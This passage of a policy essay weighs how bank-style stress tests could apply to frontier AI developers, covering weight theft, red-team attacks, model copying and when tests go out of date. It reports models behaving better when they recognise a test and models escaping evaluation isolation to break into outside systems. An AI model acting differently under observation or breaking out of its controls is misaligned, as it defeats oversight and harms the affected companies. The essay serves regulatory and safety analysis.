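That is weak evidence about the risk. Suppose five developers have each gone three years without a theft, for a total of 15 developer-years. If the chance of theft in any one year is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁵, which is still 5% when p is 18%. By the usual statistical standard, the record would be consistent with any yearly risk from almost zero to about 18%. This range assumes that the developers would have noticed a theft.

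A reverse stress test doesn't require estimating how likely a scenario is. The regulator would start from the outcome, a complete copy of the weights outside the company, and ask each developer for the easiest way it could happen. In the example, the correct answer is the backup store. Testers could then check the developer's answer with practice attacks, which already find real weaknesses. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports on one such break-in, made as part of a bug-hunting program.

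But practice attacks can't show what a thief would do with the model. A regulator might learn that a state could steal it in three days and still not know whether the theft would kill ten people or a million. The regulator could set the scenario's severity by judgment, as the Federal Reserve does, but it would have no record of past cases comparable to the recessions the Federal Reserve can draw on.

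The regulator could also choose the wrong scenario, as the Federal Reserve did when it tested banks against falling interest rates before SVB failed. A developer could pass every test of weight theft while other companies copied its model's valuable abilities by training their own models on its answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities this way, using millions of requests. That threat would need its own scenario and measures, such as how long the developer takes to spot accounts that are working together.

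### Results that go out of date

Large US banks take the test once a year, which may be too slow for AI. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 report discussed a model the company had no plans to release. A test that covered only released models would have missed that model, even though it might be the one thieves would most want to steal.

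Tests of a model's abilities can also stop being informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If two models score close to 100%, the test cannot show how much more dangerous the newer one is.

Instead of testing on a fixed schedule, a regulator could require a new test whenever a developer was about to start using a much more capable model, even internally. In 2020, the Federal Reserve wrote three new scenarios within weeks. More frequent tests would cost more, but there are only a few frontier developers to test.

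Security tests should also stay useful longer than ability tests. A new model's higher scores don't change how long it takes to cut off a stolen account, although AI may help attackers move faster. The bigger difficulty is that some defenses take years to build, so regulators would have to set today's security requirements for the models they expect in two or three years.

### Models that recognize a test

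An AI model might behave differently because a regulator is testing it, whereas a loan would not. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported that leading models could sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and that some behaved better when they classified the situation as a test. A good result may therefore overstate how safely a model behaves in ordinary use. This could happen even if the developer wanted an accurate result, whereas a bank has to game a stress test deliberately.

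This is a serious problem for a test of whether a model would try to escape human control. It matters much less when human testers try to steal a dummy file, unless the developer relies on AI models to guard its network. In tests for misuse, a developer can reduce the problem by training a model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, instead of relying on how it responds to requests for help with an attack.

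AI tests can also cause damage, whereas a bank stress test is a calculation and causes no borrower to default. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems because of an error in an outside firm's test environment. Compulsory testing would mean more evaluations of this kind, so regulators would have to check the test environment before anyone ran a dangerous model in it.

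### What a first trial could measure

The bank test's common scenario, outside checks of companies' data, and consequences that grow with the shortfall transfer fairly well to AI developers. Its single measure of all risks and its backstop that can repair the damage afterward do not. No model yet links a scenario to the harm it would cause, though researchers could build parts of one.

A first trial should therefore measure what testers can observe directly and carry no penalties. Feldberg and Metrick give similar advice for bank tests outside a crisis. They want supervisors to use severe scenarios to learn about emerging risks, and to focus more on how well banks manage risk.

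Comparing developers would be useful even without a pass mark. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies in six areas and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top. Its survey covers companies' policies and practices, while a common exercise would show how well those practices work under attack. A developer that took ten times as long as its competitors to notice a theft would know to improve its detection. The exercise could also reveal shared weaknesses, such as a supplier with access to several developers' systems.

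For each route into the company, the testers could record:

- how long the developer took to notice the theft and cut it off
- how much of the dummy file left
- how many access points were missing from the developer's list
- how long the developer took to alert the government and other affected companies

Each developer should predict its results before the test. A developer that expects to stop a thief in 25 minutes and takes 30 understands its defenses reasonably well. If it makes the same prediction but never notices the thief, its other claims about security deserve less trust.

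A second team should then repeat some of the attacks, because the result may depend on the testers' skill. If the first team copied 15% of the file and the second copied 18%, a regulator could defend a pass mark of 20%. But if the second team copied the whole file, it would be too early to attach penalties to the result.
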